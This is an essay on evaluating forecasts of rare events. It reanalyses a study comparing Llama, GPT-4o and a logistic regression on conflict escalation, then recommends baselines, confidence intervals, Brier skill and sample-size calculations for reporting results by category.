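- A logistic regression uses eleven features of recent violence, such as total deaths, volatility and trend. It does not know which country it is forecasting, and Nemkova trained it on the earlier months.

| Forecaster | Yes answers | Hits (of 132) | False alarms (of 528) | F1 |
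|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yes | 660 | 132 | 528 | 0.333 |
| Persistence | 149 | 43 | 106 | 0.306 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 78 | 178 | 0.402 |
| Llama | 456 | 110 | 346 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 273 | 68 | 205 | 0.336 |
| Llama with event counts | 201 | 42 | 159 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 154 | 24 | 130 | 0.168 |

Both language models date from 2024, so their scores do not show what current models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. ForecastBench includes questions based on ACLED. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), which used a different set of questions, found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters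 and a team of the ten best bots.

A test of a better model can still include too few events. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used 40 of ForecastBench's ACLED questions to test a system built on recent models. Only five resolved yes, and none of the 20 that asked about a tenfold increase did, so always answering no was a strong baseline.

### Llama's perfect recall in seven countries

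Llama predicted escalation in all 210 months from the seven least-covered countries, so it caught all 53 escalations but also raised 157 false alarms.

Llama's F1 scores in those countries differ because the base rates differ, not because its skill varied. It scored 0.50 in Burkina Faso, which had ten escalations, 0.42 in Yemen, which had eight, and 0.18 in Myanmar, which had three. The always-yes formula, 2p/(1 + p), gives exactly these scores. Llama needed no skill to reach an F1 of 0.50 in Burkina Faso, where the base rate was 33%, but Model B needed considerable skill to reach the same score at a base rate of 1%.

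Comparing F1 between the groups is just as misleading. Llama's F1 was 0.40 in the least-covered countries, 0.39 in the middle group and 0.10 in the most-covered countries. Always predicting yes scores 0.40, 0.37 and 0.08 in the same groups, so Llama's higher F1 in less-covered countries doesn't show that it copes well with conflicts that receive little attention.

Across all 22 countries, Llama's F1 was 0.374, compared with 0.333 for always answering yes. Llama scored higher because it distinguished between countries, not between months. In 18 countries, it gave the same answer for all 30 months: yes in 13 and no in five. Escalations occurred in only 9% of months in those five countries, so answering no avoided many false alarms. If Llama's yes answers within each country had fallen on random months, it would have had 109 hits on average, and it had 110. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives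 70 expected hits, and it had 68.

Nemkova concludes that the models "do not forecast conflict", but sort countries into categories. The counts support the claim about sorting, but they are weaker evidence that the models cannot forecast, because the main test gave them almost no information to forecast from. The model card in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) gives Llama's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, before 26 of the 30 test months. A forecaster that knows a country's history but has no news of the month in question has little reason to change its answer from one month to the next. Nemkova chose this design to isolate what the models had learned in training.

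### Five escalations in the most-covered countries

In the four most-covered countries, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 months and so missed all five that occurred. The regression caught all five, with 17 false alarms. Recall was 1.00 for the regression and 0 for GPT-4o, which is the largest gap possible. But with only five escalations, all favouring the regression, the exact McNemar p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The less conservative mid-p version gives 0.03.

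The evidence that the regression does better than guessing is much stronger. If it had placed its 22 yes answers at random among the 120 months, it would have caught all five escalations about once in 7,000 tries. Some of its success could come from recognising peaceful countries, since Belarus and Poland had no escalations. But even if it had placed all 22 yes answers at random within Iran and Israel, its chance of catching all five would have been only 0.5%. Four of the escalations were in Iran and one was in Israel, so the result is weak evidence about heavily covered countries in general.

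Part of the gap in recall also comes from the threshold. Nemkova weighted the regression's training data so that months with an escalation and months without one had equal total weight. Escalations occurred in 18% of those months, so the regression predicts an escalation when its estimate of the true risk exceeds roughly 18%. GPT-4o applied its own threshold, and a high one could explain why it never predicted an escalation in countries where only 4% of months had one.

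GPT-4o has higher accuracy than the regression, 96% compared with 86%, because it raised no false alarms. The regression is the better choice if missing an escalation is more than 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm (17 divided by 5), which seems likely for a humanitarian warning system.

### Event counts and the forecasts for Myanmar

When GPT-4o also received the event counts, its F1 for Myanmar rose from 0.18 to 0.75, the largest gain in any country for either model. The table shows the results for the other six least-covered countries.

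| Country | Escalations | Hits, without counts | Hits, with counts | F1, without counts | F1, with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Central African Republic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| South Sudan | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Yemen | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| DR Congo | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Somalia | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Myanmar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
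| All seven | 53 | 32 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o caught all three of Myanmar's escalations both with and without the counts. Without them, it answered yes in all 30 months. With them, it answered yes in only five, so its false alarms fell from 27 to 2.

Fewer false alarms are not enough to show skill, because any forecaster that switches from always answering yes to mostly answering no will raise fewer of them in a country where 27 of 30 months are quiet. It also matters how likely the five remaining yes answers were to fall on the right months by luck. Of the 4,060 ways to choose three months out of 30, 10 place all three within a given set of five. Five yes answers placed at random would therefore catch all three escalations with a probability of 10/4,060, or about 0.0025.

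Myanmar stands out only because its result was so good, so the calculation needs a correction for the other countries where the same thing could have happened. Nineteen countries had at least one escalation, and 19 × 0.0025 is about 0.05. Counting both models' results raises that to 0.09. Luck is also a likelier explanation if the three escalations fell in consecutive months and the five yes answers did too, because a randomly placed run of five would cover all three escalations about 12% of the time. With the counts, Llama caught the same three escalations with nine yes answers, which provides some support for a real effect, but it was given the same numbers.

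GPT-4o may therefore have become better at forecasting Myanmar, but it became worse at forecasting the seven countries as a whole. Its hits fell from 32 to 8, in large part because it gave 43 yes answers instead of 145. But 43 months chosen at random would have included about 11 escalations. In DR Congo, Somalia and Yemen, all 19 of its yes answers were wrong, when about five would have been right by chance. This may be because a rise in events also raises the baseline that later deaths have to exceed, so a model that predicts escalation after such a rise will often be wrong.

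A macro average would hide much of this. GPT-4o's mean F1 over the seven countries fell from 0.30 to 0.20, and Myanmar, which had 3 of the 53 escalations, accounted for more than half of the lower figure. Without Myanmar, the mean fell from 0.32 to 0.11.

Nemkova correctly reports that the counts made both models worse in the least-covered group as a whole. But the paper's example of the problem is Myanmar, the country where the counts helped GPT-4o most. It suggests that the models lack the context to interpret 200 events in three months there.

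### Does the regression win everywhere?

The abstract states that the regression outperformed both language models "in every measurable tier", but in the least-covered countries its F1 was 0.400, slightly below Llama's 0.403. Nemkova acknowledges elsewhere that the two are essentially tied, and a difference of 0.003 is too small to favour either.

Despite the tie, the two models made very different forecasts. The regression had 34 hits and 83 false alarms, while Llama, which always answered yes, had 53 hits and 157 false alarms. Llama's answers would be preferable if a miss were more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. The regression's skill in these countries is also not well established. Answering yes at random, as often as the regression did, would give about 30 hits on average, and 34 or more in roughly one test in ten. The regression's advantage over guessing is much clearer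 in the middle group, where it had 39 hits and guessing would give 26.

Nemkova also describes the regression's performance as "country-invariant", which is a claim about robustness. One piece of evidence is a rank correlation of −0.02 between a country's news coverage and the regression's F1. With 19 countries that had escalations, this is compatible with true correlations from about −0.45 to 0.45. F1 was similar in the three groups only because differences in the base rate offset differences in the error rates.

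| Logistic regression | Least covered | Middle | Most covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 25% | 22% | 4% |
| Recall | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| False-alarm rate | 53% | 30% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| F1 converted to a base rate of 20% | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.77 |

The false-alarm rate was more than three times as high in the least-covered countries as in the most-covered ones. The last figure in the table is based on five escalations and could easily be much lower in another test, but these results do not show that the regression performs equally well everywhere.

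### Unequal information

The regression beat GPT-4o with event counts by a factor of 2.4, but the two were given different data. The regression used deaths in the period just before the forecast, including the two-week baseline and whether deaths were rising, and these inputs are closely related to the definition of an escalation. The language models were given only the number of events, including events without deaths, for the three months before that period. Nemkova's argument that the fault must lie in how language models interpret numbers therefore relies on an incorrect claim that the regression used "the same data".

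Nemkova lists this difference among the paper's limitations and leaves richer prompts to later work. Giving the models the regression's eleven features as text would make the test fairer.

In the comparison without event counts, GPT-4o gave 273 yes answers and had 68 hits, while the regression gave 256 and had 78. The regression had more hits with fewer yes answers, so a lower threshold cannot explain its lead. Whether the ten extra hits are significant depends on how many escalations each model caught that the other missed, and the published totals do not include those counts.

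### One run and no intervals

The paper gives no confidence intervals for its scores. If the months are treated as independent, the delta method gives intervals of 0.34 to 0.46 for the regression's overall F1, 0.32 to 0.42 for Llama's and 0.28 to 0.40 for GPT-4o's. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference between forecasters scored on the same 660 months, but Nemkova ranks them without testing for one. Escalations in neighbouring months or countries may be related, in which case the intervals should be wider.

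Nemkova ran each model once at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word or word fragment. The paper calls the output deterministic, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services can still return different answers to the same prompt at this setting. This variation probably matters little compared with the shortage of events. In a companion paper, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), Nemkova and Indukuri ran Llama three times in each of several set-ups, at a slightly higher temperature. They give separate scores for the three runs in one set-up, where F1 was 0.282, 0.291 and 0.305.

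The paper also makes some smaller errors. It reports GPT-4o's overall F1 as 0.333, which would tie exactly with always-yes, but the figure works out at 0.336. It says Llama answered yes every time for six years, but the test has only 30 months per country. *Invisible Conflicts*, a conference version of the study that does not mention held-out months, gives Llama a recall of 0.918 in the least-covered countries, which suggests that it sometimes answered no over the longer period. The always-yes F1 for those countries is 0.344 in that version and 0.403 in the held-out months. Always-yes gives the same answer in every month, so the difference must come from the base rate, which was about 21% in the conference version and 25% in the held-out months.

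### The same models under other conditions

The companion paper adds a second set of forecasts by the same models under different conditions. Nemkova and Indukuri asked Llama and GPT-4o about escalation over the next 14 days in five of the 22 countries. This time the prompt included conflict statistics, economic indicators and the output of two other forecasting models.

| Share of escalations caught in the same five countries | Country name and period only | Detailed prompt, 14 days ahead |
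|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28 of 30 | 25 of 65 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 30 | 1 of 65 |

Llama's recall in Myanmar fell from 100% (three of three escalations) to zero (none of eight) when the prompt and forecast period changed. Because both changed at once, the comparison cannot show which was responsible.

Nemkova and Indukuri then tried to improve the forecasts by having the model identify the kind of uncertainty it faced, such as conflicting sources, and using a fixed rule to choose a matching follow-up instruction. Llama's F1 over the five countries rose from 0.278 to 0.379, and the 95% interval for the gain was 0.020 to 0.185. They stress that the gains were concentrated in Myanmar, where F1 rose from 0 to 0.353, and Ukraine, where it rose from 0.167 to 0.500. With eight escalations among Myanmar's 62 test cases, an F1 of 0.353 means either three hits in nine yes answers or six in 26. Random answers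 would do at least that well 8% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second.

They also tested the method, unchanged, on 300 cases from 12 other countries. The model scored 0.280 with the method and 0.260 without it, so the gain shrank from 0.10 to 0.02. A simpler version, which only asked the model to reflect on its forecast, scored 0.290.

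## Baselines, intervals and tests to report for each category

Checking Nemkova's conclusions required reconstructing the counts from precision and recall. Papers on rare categories would be easier to check if they listed the counts alongside intervals and the scores of simple baselines.

### A report on one category

In the running example, where border clashes are the rare category, an entry might begin: "Border clashes, named in advance, one of eight categories scored; 1,000 forecasts; 10 positive cases in 10 episodes." A table of results follows. Here it covers models A and B and two invented baselines, a persistence rule that predicts yes for a fixed time after each clash and a regression that uses a few measures of recent violence.

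| Forecaster | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall (95% interval) | F1 (95% interval) | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 10 | 0 | 990 | 1 | 0.02 | – |
| Persistence | 4 | 6 | 26 | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.74) | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.41) | 5% |
| Small regression | 6 | 4 | 16 | 0.60 (0.26 to 0.88) | 0.38 (0.16 to 0.61) | 16% |
| Model A | 6 | 4 | 14 | 0.60 (0.26 to 0.88) | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.64) | 17% |
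| Model B | 8 | 2 | 14 | 0.80 (0.44 to 0.97) | 0.50 (0.27 to 0.71) | 28% |

The entry ends with the difference between the models. If B caught all of A's hits and two more, its recall is 0.20 higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.11 to 0.47. This interval combines the two Wilson intervals and accounts for the hits the models share. Readers need it because the separate intervals for A and B do not show which model is better.

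The counts matter most because a reader can calculate any yes/no score from them, including one the testers did not choose. The number of episodes lets a reader judge whether the intervals are too narrow, as they would be if clustered cases were treated as independent. Naming the category in advance shows that the testers did not pick it because the model had a large lead there.

The last column is there because a score at a fixed threshold can reward a forecaster for misstating its probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes this point about recall, precision and F1 alike. Brier skill avoids the problem by comparing the model's Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the base rate:

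skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / base-rate Brier score)

Always forecasting 1% gives a Brier score of 0.0099. For the other rows, suppose each forecaster gave one probability to all its yes answers and another to all its no answers, and that each probability matched how often the event occurred among those answers. Model A would then have given 30% to 20 occasions and 0.4% to the other 980. Its Brier score would be 0.0082, 17% better than always forecasting 1%.

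The base rate should come from earlier data, since nobody knows the test period's rate in advance. If clashes had occurred on 3% of past occasions, always forecasting 3% would score 0.0103, and A's skill would rise to 21%. The extra skill would come from recognising that clashes had become rarer. Testers can report skill against both the past rate and the test period's rate to separate this gain from skill at picking the right occasions.

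### What beating each baseline shows

Both baselines are needed to show that Model A's F1 is 20 times that of the always-yes forecaster but only slightly above the regression's.

| Baseline | Its forecast | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The event's past frequency, every time | Its probabilities contain more than the event's frequency |
| Always yes | Yes, every time | On F1, its yes answers are right more often than random ones |
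| Most frequent | The commonest past outcome for these parties | It does more than repeat their habits |
| Most recent | Their latest outcome | It does more than repeat the last event |
| Copy | The outcome of an earlier event with the same details | It can handle events without a close precedent |
| Persistence | The present state continues | It can predict some starts or endings |
| Small regression | A weighted sum of a few measurements | Its additional data or complexity helps |

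*History Repeats Itself* (Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these rules and uses football to illustrate the difference between recency and frequency. The best guess for a player's next club is her latest one, but the best guess for the next German champion is Bayern Munich. In the paper's example, Bayern had won five of the nine titles, although another club won the last one.

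This baseline gives each past occurrence a weight of 2 to the power of −λd, where d is how many time steps ago it happened. With λ = 0, all occurrences count equally, so the baseline ranks candidates by frequency alone. With λ = 1, each time step outweighs all earlier ones together, so the most recent outcome always ranks first. Each type of relation has its own λ. For pairings that have never occurred, the baseline uses how often the candidate appears in other pairings. Compared with 11 published methods, it came first or third on three of five datasets.

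Language models have had trouble beating even simpler rules. In *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting*, from January 2026, nine models chose among 42 relations for each of about 5,500 events. They received up to 100 earlier events in each of eight settings, either unfiltered or filtered by participants, location, context or any combination of these. The frequency and recency rules used the same earlier events. The copy figure is the share of test events with an identical event among those earlier ones.

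| Earlier events shown | Frequency | Recency | Copy | Best of nine language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared participants | 43.3% | 27.3% | 12.6% | 40.6% |
| Shared participants, location and context | 40.2% | 29.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Shared location | 31.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% | 32.6% |
| No filter | 26.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 29.9% |

Across nine models and eight settings, a model beat all three rules in only six of 72 comparisons. All six were in the last two settings shown, where the earlier events were least relevant and the frequency rule was weakest. The best model score in those settings was 32.6%, well below the 43.3% that the frequency rule reached with better data. Baselines should therefore get the most useful history available, because beating a weaker baseline means little.

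Graph-based models trained on the earlier years beat the rules, scoring 48% to 50% on the last 24 months, compared with at most 46.9% for the frequency rule. The nine language models were also small, with 4 to about 20 billion parameters. In a separate check, OpenAI's much better-known GPT-5.2 scored 1.4 points below one of the small models, but newer models may do better.

These accuracies are computed over all relations, so common relations dominate them. On a rare category, the most-frequent rule is a very weak baseline because it almost never predicts a rare outcome, so its recall is close to zero. Persistence, a small regression and the base rate are stronger baselines there.

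Conflict researchers have developed good baselines of this kind. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) compares its models with five. One predicts values close to the last observed number of deaths, and another always predicts zero. The other three draw on the past 12 months in the same place, the past 12 months in that place and its neighbours, and the past 20 years in that place. The comparison covers six yearly test windows and leaves two months between the training and test data.

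How hard a baseline is to beat also depends on the measure. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), a neural network clearly beat a no-change forecast on average precision and ROC area, but the no-change forecast remained competitive on the Brier score. Testers should therefore score the baselines with every measure they use for the model.

A persistence baseline cannot predict the first clash in a quiet place, which makes it useful for finding out what a model can do. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own model, which learns only from past fighting, and suggests scoring onsets in quiet zones separately. A category score that mixes onsets with continuing violence can be high even if the model misses every onset.

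### How many events a test needs

Testers can estimate the necessary number of events before they begin. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula from the statistician N. M. Buderer. For an expected recall r, a margin of error L and a base rate p, the number of forecasts needed is

N = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / (L² × p)

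Measuring a recall of 0.60 to within 0.10 takes about 92 positive cases. At a base rate of 1%, that means about 9,200 forecasts, nine times as many as in the running example. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) recommends intervals no wider than 0.10, which is a margin of 0.05 and requires four times as many cases.

| Aim | Positive cases | Forecasts at a 1% base rate |
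|---|---|---|
| Recall of 0.60, to within 0.10 | 92 | 9,200 |
| Recall of 0.60, to within 0.05 | 369 | 36,900 |
| F1 of 0.40, to within 0.10 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Detect B's lead over A, if B catches everything A does | 39 | 3,900 |
| Detect B's lead over A, if A alone catches 10% of events and B alone 30% | about 85 | 8,500 |

The F1 row uses Whittle and colleagues' method with model A's precision and recall. The last two rows give the number of events needed for an exact McNemar test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point difference in recall.

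All these figures assume independent cases. If each episode fills ten rows and the correlation within episodes is 0.5, the number of positive cases needed rises from 92 to about 506, or about 51 episodes.

Medical researchers often use a rule of thumb instead. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) treats such rules as only a starting point, because the precision of a score also depends on the model and the setting. The paper simulates tests of a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the event. Among patients given a risk below 5%, the estimated share who had the event ranged from 0 to about 30% across tests. Checking a model's probabilities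 therefore also requires many events.

The sample size has to be calculated separately for each category. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* evaluates a test for many infections at once, and its planners assumed an average prevalence of 10%. They collected 1,482 new specimens, but an infection with a prevalence of 1% would supply only about 15 positives. They had expected this shortage and planned to add stored and artificial specimens for the rarer infections. Event forecasters can similarly add past cases of a rare event to measure recall, provided the model has not already learned the outcomes. But they cannot calculate precision or F1 from the enlarged sample, because its base rate is artificial.

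Often no such cases exist. At 1,000 forecasts a year, 92 events with a base rate of 1% would take about nine years. Testers then have three options:

- They can pool related categories, for instance by scoring curfews together with other administrative sanctions. They should choose the groups before seeing the scores, and the result applies only to the group.
- They can extend the period or add more places. For a language model, the added events must fall after its training data ends. A long period may also include real changes in how events arise, so results by year are still necessary.
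- They can report the counts without ranking the models. "A caught 6 of 10 clashes and B caught 8, with 14 false alarms each" is accurate and useful, and does not imply that B would win again.

### Tests that bear on robustness

Even a complete table covers only one set of conditions. Before testing a model under different conditions, testers should state which score ought to stay stable, what will change and how large a drop they would accept, as Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness requires.

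Finding no significant drop is weak evidence of stability when events are few. If model B predicted 8 of 10 clashes in one year and 8 of 10 in the next, the 95% interval for the change in its recall would run from −0.34 to 0.34. Showing that the change was smaller than 0.10 in either direction would take about 123 clashes in each year, even if measured recall was 0.80 both times. Showing that a model is robust therefore usually takes more data than showing that it beats another model.

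Four kinds of change are especially relevant to event forecasts.

Testers freeze the model and its threshold and score it on several later periods. If they retrain the model before each period, they test whether the method keeps working rather than whether a fixed model does.

**Unseen regions.** Testers leave a region out of the training data and then score the model there. This is harder with language models, whose training data covers almost every country. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* partly addresses this by consistently swapping the names of countries. Accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points, so the models depended little on memorized information about particular countries. Swapping the names of relations as well produced changes ranging from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 9.2.

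Removing positive cases at random to lower the base rate reveals little about the model, because the average effect on F1 follows from its formula. A better test compares naturally quiet and violent periods, in which the kinds of events may differ as well as their number.

**Changed label rules.** Testers score the same forecasts under another reasonable definition of the event, such as a 50% rise in deaths instead of a 30% rise. Corrections to the data allow a similar test. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Harel and colleagues, 2026) corrected the dates of 4,700 cyber incidents, about 30% of its records. The median correction was 25 days and the main forecasts covered 30 days, so many incidents could have moved into or out of the forecast window. Scoring the forecasts with both sets of dates would show how much the date errors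 affect the results.

### What three recent papers report

Fesenko and colleagues already follow much of this advice. They predicted whether an organisation would suffer a reported cyber incident, using news articles and podcasts. They rebuilt the leading earlier method, which relies on weaknesses in an organisation's network, and improved it before comparing it with their own. The improved baseline had an area under the ROC curve of 0.775, and combining it with news raised this to 0.813. They give confidence intervals for these areas and report that one smaller gain was not significant. All test cases date from 2024 and 2025, after the language model's training data ends.

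The paper's results by category are less informative. It reports that the news-based model caught a larger share of attacks by states and activists than by criminals, but gives neither the number of attacks of each type nor intervals for recall. False alarms have no attacker, so testers cannot divide them by attacker type, but testers could report the overall false-alarm rate at the threshold used.

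That threshold gave the highest F1 in a sample where 42% of cases were incidents. The share was that high because of how many organisations without incidents the researchers chose to include. Predicting an incident every time would give an F1 of 0.59 on that sample. The news-based model's ROC area of 0.71 is compatible with a recall of about 0.70 at a false-alarm rate of 40%. With those rates, 56% of a model's alarms would be correct in this sample, but fewer than 2% would be correct if 1% of organisations had an incident in a given month.

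This effect can be large. In *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, 14% of the patients in the highest-risk fifth had an attack when the sample kept the natural base rate, compared with 64% when the sample included extra cases. The two designs also used separately trained models, so the base rate may not explain the whole gap.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkTank-ME*, trained a separate language model on events from each of 35 countries and regions, then combined the models' forecasts of the target of an action. They report micro-averages, macro-averages and accuracy for individual countries, and they used test events that occurred after the period covered by the base model's training data. Their best combination had a macro-average accuracy of 25.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-4o and 22.6% for a single model trained on all the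 data.

The paper lists eight of the 35 countries, and GPT-4o did better than the best combination in four of them. In Israel, GPT-4o scored 22.2% and the combination scored 18.3%. Without the number of test questions for each country, readers cannot tell how reliable these differences are. With 300 questions, a score of 18% would have a margin of error of about 4 points, as large as GPT-4o's lead in Israel.

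A frequency baseline would also help explain the high scores in Yemen, where the combination scored 51.6%. Even the untrained model scored 34.0% there, about twice its score in any other listed country. One likely reason is that events in Yemen often involve the same few parties. If so, always naming the most common one might score well.

*PRISM* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the other two papers in assessing probabilities. Its system uses language models only to extract factors from news about conflicts, and a statistical model turns these into a forecast. The paper reports an ROC area of 0.821 and an average calibration error of 0.058. The system also gives each forecast as a set of possible outcomes, meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. The sets contained the true outcome 90.8% of the time and averaged 1.38 outcomes each.

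Reporting the overall coverage of prediction sets is good practice, but it can hide failures on rare events. If an event happens on 5% of occasions, a forecaster whose set always contains only "no" has 95% coverage and misses every event. Coverage should also be reported separately for the occasions when the event occurred. The average size of the sets matters too. If yes and no are the only outcomes and no set is empty, an average of 1.38 means that 38% of the forecasts left both possibilities open.

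### Readers who want one number

The tables are long, but each category needs only one row of counts for each model, and the remaining scores can go in an appendix or a data file. Most readers want a single score. That is reasonable when they have to choose a model, but the score should then reflect their decision.

Suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. In the running example, never predicting a clash gives a loss of 100 units, model A gives 54 and model B gives 34. Compared with never predicting a clash, B reduces the loss by 66%, A by 46% and the small regression by 44%. These figures are easier to act on than F1. A user who considers a miss 50 times as bad can recalculate them from the counts.

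When the forecasts don't serve a particular decision, Brier skill with an interval is a reasonable headline score. Common categories can dominate it if testers pool all categories, so a paper about rare events should add a second score for a group of rare categories chosen in advance. For a category with three positive cases, "caught two of three, with five false alarms" is shorter than an F1 score with its interval, and readers are less likely to mistake it for a precise measurement.
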